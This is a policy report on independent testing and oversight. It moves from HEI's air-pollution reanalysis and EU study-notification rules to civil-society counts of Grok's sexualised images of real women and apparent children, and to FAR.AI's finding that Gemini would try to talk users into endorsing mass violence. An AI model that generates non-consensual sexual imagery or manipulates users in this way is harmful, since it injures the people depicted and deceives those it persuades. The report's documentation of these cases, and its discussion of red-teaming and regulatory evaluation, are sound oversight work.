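HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over data. Harvard's Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society (ACS) study of 552,138 adults had found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set a new limit on fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel.

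Critics argued that the researchers had not allowed enough for smoking and lack of exercise, and that their pollution measurements covered too few years. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data. Harvard and the ACS had promised the participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the records. In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead, and the ACS later joined the request.

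The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute chose the reanalysis team. Thirteen groups applied to a panel of nine experts. The panel checked the best candidates for three kinds of conflict: research meant to advance a position on the new limit, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's own scientific review. It picked a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

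Critics will find it harder to dismiss research if they have helped to choose its questions. The panel included Suresh Moolgavkar, a published critic of this kind of research, and a separate advisory board had members from Mobil and the United Auto Workers union.

In March 1998 all parties signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team got complete access to the records on a secure computer system but could not share them and had to return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers took no part in the new analysis, but they answered questions and could publish comments on the results.

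The team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. A relative risk of 1.26 means a 26% higher death rate.

| Study | Difference in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities | Original relative risk | Recalculated relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

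The two studies covered different ranges of pollution, so these figures are not directly comparable. If each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor, as the standard model assumes, then

relative risk = e^(β × difference in pollution)

For the recalculated Six Cities figure, β is ln(1.28) ÷ 18.6, or 0.0133, so a difference of 10 micrograms goes with a death rate about 14% higher. The same calculation for the ACS study gives 7%. The original researchers had calculated correctly, but their two estimates differed by a factor of two. Chance may explain much of that gap, since one study covered only six cities.

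Krewski's team then tried many other ways of analysing the data, and most of them changed the results very little. There were some exceptions:

- Adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, to the model weakened the link between fine particles and deaths.
- So did allowing for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, which means that they don't count as fully independent evidence.
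- The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths, so neither the EPA nor the industry got the result that would have suited it best. HEI's reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind could prove cause and effect. A longer HEI analysis of the ACS data again confirmed the risk, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

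The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to the report in July 2000, and it could not control how a later government would use the science. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026). The agency still accepted that these pollutants contribute to early deaths, but said the monetary values were too uncertain. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against the change, notes that in 2024 the agency had expected a tighter limit on particles to bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion by 2032.

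### Public checks on company studies

In the EU, a company that wants approval for a pesticide or a genetically modified crop has to supply the safety studies, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses. More than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate and for public authorities to commission such studies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) cites the petition, along with wider public concern that EFSA relied mainly on industry research.

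The EU did not take the studies away from companies. It made them harder to hide:

1. A company that commissions or carries out a study to support an application must promptly tell EFSA its title, its scope, the laboratory and the planned dates.
2. The laboratory must send its own notice, naming the company.
3. EFSA compares the application with the notices. If the company has used a study that it never notified, or left out one that it did, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason.
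4. The company can apply again once it has supplied what was missing, but EFSA waits six months before starting the assessment.
5. EFSA publishes the notices only after the company has applied. If the company gives up on the product, they stay secret.

The laboratory's notice is the best part of the design, because a company can't hide a study unless the laboratory breaks the rules too. A six-month delay might not deter a company whose hidden study would keep its product off the market, but the company would also have to hand over the study. Laboratories outside the EU are a weak point because they have to send notices only where an international agreement requires it.

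This is much weaker than preregistration because a title and a scope don't commit the researchers to a main outcome or a method of analysis. A company could still emphasise whichever result looked best. The rules are stricter for renewing an approval, when a company must describe the design of its planned studies and EFSA invites public comments on them.

The reform also lets the European Commission ask EFSA to commission verification studies, at public expense, in "exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results". These studies may go beyond the evidence in dispute. The EU had already paid for follow-up trials after Séralini's rat study, and the reform gives it a standing procedure for doing so. Companies still have to prove that their products are safe. Otherwise, they could submit weak studies and leave taxpayers to pay for better ones.

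AI developers do much of their testing in-house, so there is often no outside laboratory to send a second notice. They can also run thousands of automated tests in a day, and a regulator would learn little from a full list. A more useful rule would require notice of every formal test of a specified risk, such as manipulation, on any model the developer plans to release. Outside evaluators would send their own notices.

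### Paying outsiders to hire their own experts

Some governments have paid consumer groups and residents to bring their own evidence. A 1975 law let the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, cover the costs of groups that took part in its rulemaking, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. A group had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard and that the FTC needed to hear to decide fairly, and had to show that it could not afford to take part. The FTC could spend up to $1 million a year, roughly $6 million in today's money. No more than a quarter of that could go to businesses that the rule would regulate or to their representatives.

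Businesses and members of Congress complained that a few consumer groups got much of the money and mostly supported the FTC's staff. The FTC was open to this complaint because it both proposed the rules and decided whom to pay to comment on them. Congress tightened the scheme in 1980 and abolished it in 1994.

Congress created a narrower scheme in 1986 under Superfund, the programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. A group of people living near one of the worst sites can get up to $50,000 for a technical adviser, who explains the official findings and helps the group comment on the clean-up plan. The group normally must contribute 20% of the total cost, often as volunteers' time, so a full grant supports a project of $62,500. The companies responsible for the pollution can't apply.

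The EPA has made a few hundred of these grants since 1988, while more than 1,700 sites have been on its priority list. Groups have complained about the paperwork, which is a heavy burden for volunteers. The grant also can't pay for drilling wells or taking new samples, so the adviser can criticise the EPA's data but not check it.

In California, the regulator of electricity, gas and telephone companies pays groups afterwards:

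1. Early in a case, the group gives notice that it will claim its costs. It must show financial hardship, for instance that each member has too little at stake to justify the expense.
2. It takes part in the case with its own lawyers and experts.
3. After the decision, it submits its bills.
4. The regulator decides which parts of the group's work made a "substantial contribution" to the decision and pays for those at market rates.
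5. The company concerned pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

The awards come to several million dollars a year, and one group, The Utility Reform Network, has received a large share. Paying for useful work discourages groups from padding a case with irrelevant studies. But a group that spends $100,000 on an expert and is reimbursed for half loses $50,000, and it may wait many months for the other $50,000. Established organisations can bear that risk much more easily than new ones. They may also learn to bring the kind of evidence that the regulator tends to accept.

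These schemes help the weaker side present its case, on the theory that the regulator will judge better after hearing both sides. None of them tries to produce neutral research. For AI, a ban on collecting new data would remove most of the benefit, because the research is usually meant to test the product. The FTC's old limit of $1 million a year would pay for two projects the size of the manipulation study that Founders Pledge funded at FAR.AI. A separate body could choose the recipients to avoid repeating the FTC's mistake.

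### Foundations attached to an agency

A charity can also raise outside money for a public agency's research. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes one for NIST, the parent agency of CAISI. The foundation could hire technical experts without the limits on government pay and set up quick evaluations of new models. Companies, philanthropists and individuals could donate.

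Congress has created several such foundations. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role in Shaping AI* (Langevin, 2024) reports that the foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had raised $1.2 billion since it began, the one for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) $1.6 billion, and the one for agricultural research $124 million. The Federation, where Langevin works, gives a higher figure for the CDC's foundation, $2.2 billion. These sums show that the model can raise money, at least for health, but they don't measure the quality or independence of the research.

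Two cases suggest how donors can gain influence. The National Football League pledged money for research on brain disease through the NIH's foundation, then allegedly tried to influence which scientists got the grant. The NIH kept the team it had selected and paid for the study itself. Coca-Cola also gave the CDC's foundation money for research on obesity and diet.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that donors to a NIST foundation have no say in how it runs projects, disclose their interests and never give anonymously. These rules would stop a donor from choosing the researchers, but the football case shows that a donor can still withdraw its funding. A foundation that expects to ask the same companies for money next year has a reason to avoid projects they would dislike. This problem is worse for AI than for health because a single $10 million donation would equal CAISI's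 annual budget. The most likely corporate donors are also the companies whose models CAISI tests.

Members of Congress introduced bills for a NIST foundation in June and July 2024, but that Congress ended without passing them. The foundation was still a proposal when the Federation of American Scientists returned to the idea after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that a foundation would not provide enough lasting technical capacity. It recommends a national laboratory that the government would fund and an outside organisation would run, with a small version costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That would remove the problem of company donors, but the laboratory would depend on annual appropriations and the government's priorities.

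### Adapting these designs to AI

HEI's separation of choosing studies from judging them would be easy to copy, since it takes little more than two committees and a rule that everything gets published. Its data agreement is a useful precedent too. AI companies have good reasons to keep users' conversations and model weights private, as Harvard did with its participants' records. A company and its critics could agree on an outside team, give it full access on a secure system and publish its methods and results without releasing the data.

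The Six Cities and ACS studies both used the national death index, and other organisations had measured air pollution for years, so the reanalysis could draw on outside records. When the auditors couldn't check the ACS study's pollution data, Krewski's team built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results. That would be hard to do for chatbots, because no public body keeps comparable records of what people ask them and what answers they get. A regulator would have to require companies to preserve such records before a dispute began.

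HEI has also worked with a fairly stable industry. Many of the manufacturers that made vehicles when it began still do, and a three-year reanalysis of the harm from exhaust was still useful when it came out. A chatbot would be out of use by the time such a long reanalysis was finished. Slow, careful review makes more sense for questions about methods, such as whether a manipulation test predicts real changes of mind, than for the scores of particular models.

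AI companies already pay into shared funds. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the AI Safety Fund described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, and the UK also has a pooled fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators who test companies' models. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would no longer rely on the company they were testing to pay them, and the fund would rotate them after a set period.

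Like HEI, this plan keeps sponsors at a distance from researchers, but it lacks HEI's balance of sponsors. Nearly all the money would come from the industry, perhaps with some from charities. Rival AI companies would probably be glad to see each other's faults exposed, but they share an interest in tests that don't lead to stricter rules for everyone. A government contribution and board seats for groups that represent users would help.

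An endowment would protect a research body from donors who might withdraw their support. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an irrevocable endowment for a new AI governance institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. If the institute spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $300 million. Meta put a similar amount, $280 million, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on the company's platforms. Wallsten's institute would not test models, though, and a body that did would also have to pay for computing power and engineers.

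The law already required vehicle makers to study the health effects of their products, which gave them a reason to pay for HEI. Most AI companies in the United States have no similar legal duty. In the EU, the Commission could offer to accept research from a jointly funded institute as part of the evidence that a developer has met its duty to assess systemic risks. Companies would then have a reason to join and keep paying.

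## Civil society tests of deployed AI systems and the regulators' response

Once an AI product is on the market, civil society groups can test it without a contract or the company's consent. The best recent example concerns Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children, for instance by putting them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a non-profit based in Paris, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an Anglo-American campaign group, measured how common these images were.

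### Counting the images

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the AI Forensics study. On 2 January the group collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and 20,000 images that Grok had generated, all dating from 25 December to 1 January. It did not filter either set by content. The group's later briefing, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), wrongly describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images. The original analysis found only that at least a quarter of them were.

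Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to classify each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a public figure. The model classified 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images were classified as showing public figures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The margin of error for a sample that small is about 10 percentage points either way, so the check could detect large classification errors but could miss a slight bias.

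CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results: 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, and 101 of them appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled these up to the full set:

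- All sexualised images: 4.62 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 3.0 million
- Sexualised images of children: 4.62 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 = 23,300

The New York Times made a third estimate, published the same day in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). It covered only images of women.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
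| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 11 days from 29 December | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

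The three results are more consistent than they seem. In the AI Forensics data, women in minimal attire made up 0.53 × 0.81, or 43%, of all images, which is close to the newspaper's 41%. AI Forensics gets its core funding from foundations, including Open Society Foundations, and lobbies for stricter enforcement. But the newspaper used different software and got nearly the same figure, so the group's views probably had little effect on its result.

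CCDH's estimate for children is much less certain. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics, checking by hand, found only 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among its 20,000, and at that rate CCDH's total would be about 7,000. The two groups used different definitions and mostly covered different days, and it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. That figure is the middle of CCDH's range, not the minimum, and CCDH's category, which includes swimwear, is broader than many legal definitions of such material.

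None of the three counts measured consent. CCDH's definition of sexualised would include the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December. But an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all three million images as non-consensual. Most of them probably were, since AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly always to somebody else's post, though that figure includes people who were only asking Grok a question.

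By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But X had also limited image generation to paying users a few days earlier, and verified users had accounted for only 22% of the images before that. Some of the drop may therefore have come from a change in who was requesting images. Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit material than its account on X.

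### What the counts could prove in law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The counts show that a serious risk had become real, and the users' prompts show that no technical trick was necessary. But the Commission has to prove that X failed to assess the risk or to act on it, and X's own documents are better evidence of that. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X had produced and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics stated in its first report that it was not offering a legal assessment.

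Britain's Online Safety Act also regulates what a platform does about illegal content, including how it handles reports from users. CCDH found that 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That suggests slow removal, though it doesn't show whether anyone had reported those images to X.

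To prosecute somebody over a single image, the authorities need the image itself and usually some evidence about the person in it, so individual files can help them but an extrapolated total can't. AI Forensics documented the images in the worst cases it found, though it published only the prompts. It also passed suspected images of minors from Grok's app and website to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation whose reports of illegal content get priority under the DSA.

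Reuters journalists addressed the problem of consent by running a test instead of counting. They asked Grok to sexualise photographs and in some cases told it that the person had not agreed, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Reuters reported that in a second round Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, a lower rate than in the first round. It couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the model or the difference was random. It also reported that rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests. With only 43 prompts the rate is imprecise, but the comparison is good evidence that working safeguards were feasible.

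American states have taken another approach, accusing the companies of misleading consumers about safety. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, reports that the two states sued on similar grounds in November 2026. Oregon's complaint contrasts the companies' published promises with how Grok behaved, and also challenges Grok's design. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, and Virginia up to $2,500.

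Oregon says Musk's statement that he knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors from Grok was misleading. Evidence of harmful images doesn't necessarily disprove a statement like this. Most of the 30 images that AI Forensics found showed girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, so the companies could argue that few of them were nudes, or that Musk had not seen them. The companies can still contest all the allegations, and a spokesperson said that they act against accounts and notify the police when users try to defeat the safeguards.

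### What set the investigations off

The order of events rules out some claims about the studies' influence.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Study already public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation | Neither |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | AI Forensics |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying users | AI Forensics |
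| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation | AI Forensics |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation, and X announces limits on editing photos of real people | AI Forensics |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | Both |

CCDH's estimate came too late to have caused any of these except the last. AI Forensics published on 5 January, early enough to have influenced those that followed the French investigation, but the scandal was already public. French lawmakers had complained, and victims were objecting on X. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on 31 December Copyleaks, a detection company, estimated that about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute was appearing in the stream it observed. Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting* recounts that on 3 January Reuters counted 102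 requests for bikini edits in ten minutes. On 7 January, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gave an independent researcher's figure of 6,700 images an hour.

Ofcom attributed its investigation to "deeply concerning reports", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), without singling out a study. Regulators would very probably have acted in January without either group's work. The studies more likely helped by showing that the problem was widespread, which a collection of shocking examples can't do, and by giving the authorities a baseline for judging X's changes. AI Forensics also contributed more directly by sending files to the French authorities and by working with WIRED on Grok's website and app, which had received less attention.

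In August 2025, four months before the flood of images, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and its allies had already asked for an investigation of Grok's "spicy" mode, after a journalist used it to make nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift. Their request described a foreseeable risk, but they could not yet cite millions of public images as evidence.

### Where the cases stand

The Commission's first step was to preserve evidence by extending an existing order so that X had to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to the Greek news report *Επίσημη έρευνα κατά του ΑΙ chatbot του Έλον Μασκ, Grok* from Newsbeast. Outsiders who can collect what a chatbot publishes still have no way to stop a company from deleting records of what its staff knew.

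*EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* (Jones, 2026) reports that when the formal investigation opened on 26 January, a senior official said there were grounds to believe that X had not carried out a specific risk assessment before introducing Grok's functions in Europe. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) says the Commission can impose interim measures or accept binding promises from X. The Commission had not decided the case at the start of December. If it needs X to keep the documents into 2027, it will have to extend the order again.

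Slow decisions are normal under the DSA. The Commission has provisionally found breaches in 20 cases but has fined only three companies, according to *Soziale Medien*, a German news report by inSüdthüringen. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions must withstand legal challenges and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

Ofcom has gathered its evidence and is deciding whether X broke the law. As of its October update, it had not issued a provisional decision. If it does, X will have a chance to reply. Ofcom has already secured some changes. While collecting evidence, it found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed the problem, which counting Grok's images would not have revealed.

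Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. The company still agreed to stop people using the service to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Voluntary changes like this need checking. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

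The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, added to the AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. In its January briefing, AI Forensics had mostly recommended that the Commission and the AI Office use existing law, by investigating X's risk assessment and xAI's compliance with the voluntary code it had signed, and that they explain how the DSA and the AI Act fit together. It had not asked for a ban. Vergnolle also doubts that new rules are the best answer while the old ones go unenforced. Still, a ban may suit outside testers better, because they can check for themselves whether a tool undresses people on request, whereas they need a company's documents to judge whether it assessed a risk properly.

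### FAR.AI and Gemini

Grok's images were public, so researchers could count what real users had asked for and received. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so outsiders who want to study them have to run their own, as FAR.AI did in its test of persuasion. Google's Gemini refused when testers asked it directly, but it would still try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. A developer that checked only direct requests would have missed this behavior.

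Google's response cut Gemini's compliance on the tested topics by more than 50 percentage points, so the model must have been complying more than half the time before. The link between testing and a product change is clearer here than in the Grok studies, because Google acted after a specific disclosure and without pressure from a public scandal. However, the account comes from Founders Pledge, which later gave FAR.AI a grant for work on similar tests. The figure also covers only the topics FAR.AI had tested, so further tests with new topics and new indirect wordings would be needed to see how far the improvement extends.

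### Working for regulators without a contract

Marc Faddoul, the founder and director of AI Forensics, described his group's dealings with regulators in *We can have retaliation against us*, an interview by Ströbele Romero for the German news site netzpolitik.org. The group usually chooses its own investigations and takes the results to the authorities. Sometimes a regulator requests specific work, but it doesn't always pay for it. AI Forensics does some of this work free because it serves the group's mission, which in effect means that the foundations funding the group subsidise the regulator. Faddoul said the group could not do this systematically.

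Much of the available public money comes through the EU's Horizon research programme, which typically funds three-year projects by consortia of ten or more organisations. Nobody can predict three years ahead which product will need testing. Faddoul gave the example of age verification, which has become a political priority but was not one two years earlier. Researchers planning a Horizon project on image generators in 2023 could hardly have anticipated Grok's public account. Faddoul wants shorter, more flexible grants that don't require a large consortium.

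He thinks regulators' main problem is a lack of people with the right skills rather than a shortage of staff. He said public institutions are also not good at the "adversarial methods" his group uses, such as automatically collecting data that a platform does not offer to researchers. Politics also steers the agenda by influencing which findings get used, regardless of who funds the work. Intimate images made without consent are a priority on both sides of the Atlantic, while climate disinformation has become less of one.

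When AI Forensics submits evidence, the Commission confirms receipt but doesn't tell the group what is in a case or when it will decide. This makes it hard for the group to plan follow-up tests or prepare for hostile publicity. But Faddoul said he would not ask for more information, because knowing less protects his staff.

### Exposure and retaliation

Secrecy did not protect them in an earlier case against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, and a document from the case later became public in the United States. Faddoul said it named his group without redaction, and he blamed the US Department of Justice for the leak. However, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published the 183-page decision after obtaining it by subpoena. MLex's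 *Reasons for EU’s €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026) confirms this. The committee openly released the decision, but not the whole investigative file.

The document was "inconsistently redacted", according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, with most of X's figures on researchers' applications blacked out. The Commission published its own version months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

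This was part of a wider investigation. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee says it subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments because it believes European law pushes them to censor speech in the United States. People can reasonably debate this for rules on disinformation, but the European Commission fined X over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data. According to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Privacy concerns after US report exposes EU officials and NGO staff*, a congressional report left the names of NGO staff visible in thousands of emails while hiding those of company employees. At least one person named was reconsidering travel to the United States.

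They had some reason to worry. After the fine, Musk threatened a response against "the individuals who took this action against me". Two weeks later the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on a former European commissioner and four disinformation researchers. Musk had already sued CCDH in 2023, claiming it had illegally collected data that showed a rise in hate speech on X. A judge dismissed the suit, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its estimate for Grok, and defending even a hopeless claim for several years is expensive for a charity.

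The Commission's procedures contribute to the risk. The Commission generally presumes that the evidence in its DSA cases should stay confidential, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). But an accused company has to see the evidence to defend itself, and an American committee can then subpoena the company for it.

### Data access under Article 40

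Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required companies to give researchers data that is already public on their services, in real time where possible. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure and studying systemic risks in the EU. Article 40(4), in full effect since October 2025, covers data that is not public. Researchers apply for it through a national regulator and have to meet further conditions.

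Researchers cannot study millions of public posts by opening them one at a time, so they need bulk access. X offered them roughly the same access that it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month, but it rejected most applicants. For the first five months it had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. Three employees handled the requests part-time.

One of the refusals concerned the problem that Grok later made famous. In June 2025 the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help detect accounts promoting nudification apps. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X refused with a standard text, on the grounds that the application had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU. The group complained in July and never got a reply. Apple and Google gave access to app-store data fairly easily, while Meta attached burdensome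 conditions. AlgorithmWatch was studying other companies' tools, so the data might not have revealed anything about Grok, but it could have shown how X dealt with the same kind of abuse.

The Commission fined X €40 million, a third of the total fine, for its failures over data access. The decision established that companies may not charge eligible researchers for public data, and that researchers don't need a university post or an address in the EU. X also has to stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. Researchers don't need permission in advance, although X can block a scraper until the researcher proves that they qualify.

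These rights leave a large gap for chatbots. They apply to Grok's public posts on X but not to its output on its own website and app, which AI Forensics says the DSA does not currently cover. For most chatbots, testers therefore have to open ordinary accounts and accept the company's terms.

### A safe harbour

Faddoul wants a much stronger safe harbour for public-interest research, along with support from European institutions when foreign politicians or companies attack the researchers. The Commission's ruling on scraping already amounts to a partial safe harbour. A fuller version would also protect people who create test accounts or try to get past a chatbot's safeguards in good faith.

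The reasons X has given for resisting researchers suggest how companies would object to a safe harbour for testers. X cited data protection when it refused applicants from outside the EU. It also argued that Article 40 covers the design of a platform, not what bad actors do on it. In the CCDH case, Musk's side claimed that collecting the data was itself unlawful. The Commission rejected the first two arguments, but privacy is a serious concern when a dataset contains sexualised pictures of real people. A safe harbour could require testers to store data securely and not publish such images, as AI Forensics chose to do with the worst of its material.

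Companies could also fairly object that they can't tell a tester from an abuser, since someone caught asking Grok to undress a child could falsely claim to be a researcher. Testers could address this by filing their plan with a regulator before they start, which would prove their purpose without warning the company. Some tests would still need explicit permission in criminal law, because in many countries creating sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, and a company can't change that through its terms or by waiving them.

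A European safe harbour would not stop an American visa ban or a subpoena. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping staff names out of the evidence it shares. Concealing the organisation's identity would be harder, because a company that wants to challenge a test has a fair claim to know who ran it.

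## Contracts to evaluate AI models for regulators

AI Forensics does some of its work for regulators unpaid, but the AI Office has also paid for technical help, through a tender it announced in spring 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, put the budget at €9,080,000 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. By July the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, as the auditing firm BABL AI noted in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

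The AI Office divided the work into six lots, and the winners who have described their contracts expect them to last about three years. If the lots are equal in value, each is worth roughly €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, which is enough to pay a few specialists.

### What the AI Office is buying

Five of the lots deal with one kind of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, a looser category of harms to society. The sixth pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents, whatever the risk. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the official notice, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots:

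1. Hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model (an account of how an AI model could contribute to harm), specific scenarios, and thresholds.
2. Fit existing public tests into that risk model.
3. Build new tests that are "private to the Commission".
4. Write a standard procedure and a report template for assessing risk with these tests.
5. Carry out complex evaluations on request. They include red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.
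6. Brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

The thresholds may be the most important item. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks has no numerical limit, so whoever drafts the thresholds helps decide what the duty means in practice. The AI Office can reject a draft, and its staff do some of this work themselves. The European Commission (2026) wrote in a July recruitment notice that the office designs its own tools, methods and evaluation framework. But a small team may find it hard to argue with the specialists it has hired.

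The same contractors can also draft a threshold, build the test for it and run the test. The Health Effects Institute separates such jobs. The AI Office could get some of the same protection by asking contractors on one lot to review the tests from another.

Uplift studies could quickly use up a lot's budget. Suppose 20% of novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using a search engine, and 40% do so with a chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs about 80 people in each group. At €1,000 per person for pay and laboratory time, it would cost €160,000. If the chatbot raises success only to 30%, the study needs about 290 people per group and costs €580,000, more than an average lot's budget for a year. The AI Office will probably have to rely on automated tests for most models and save uplift studies for the few that look most worrying.

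The British institute, AISI, buys similar work through smaller contracts. A nine-month contract listed by Contracts Finder (2024) required the supplier to plan a full set of tests for AI-assisted cyberattacks, write the questions, and justify the tests' coverage and robustness. Find a Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists 18 bids for a later contract, which suggests some competition for this work. AISI also paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its risk assessment methods, according to Find a Tender. The AI Office's notice includes no similar review, though one would cost less than 1% of the budget.

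### The contractors

FAR.AI, the non-profit research group that tested Gemini for manipulation, leads the work on CBRN risks. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) gives the division of labour:

| Organisation | Role | Speciality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and red-teaming |
| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
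| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
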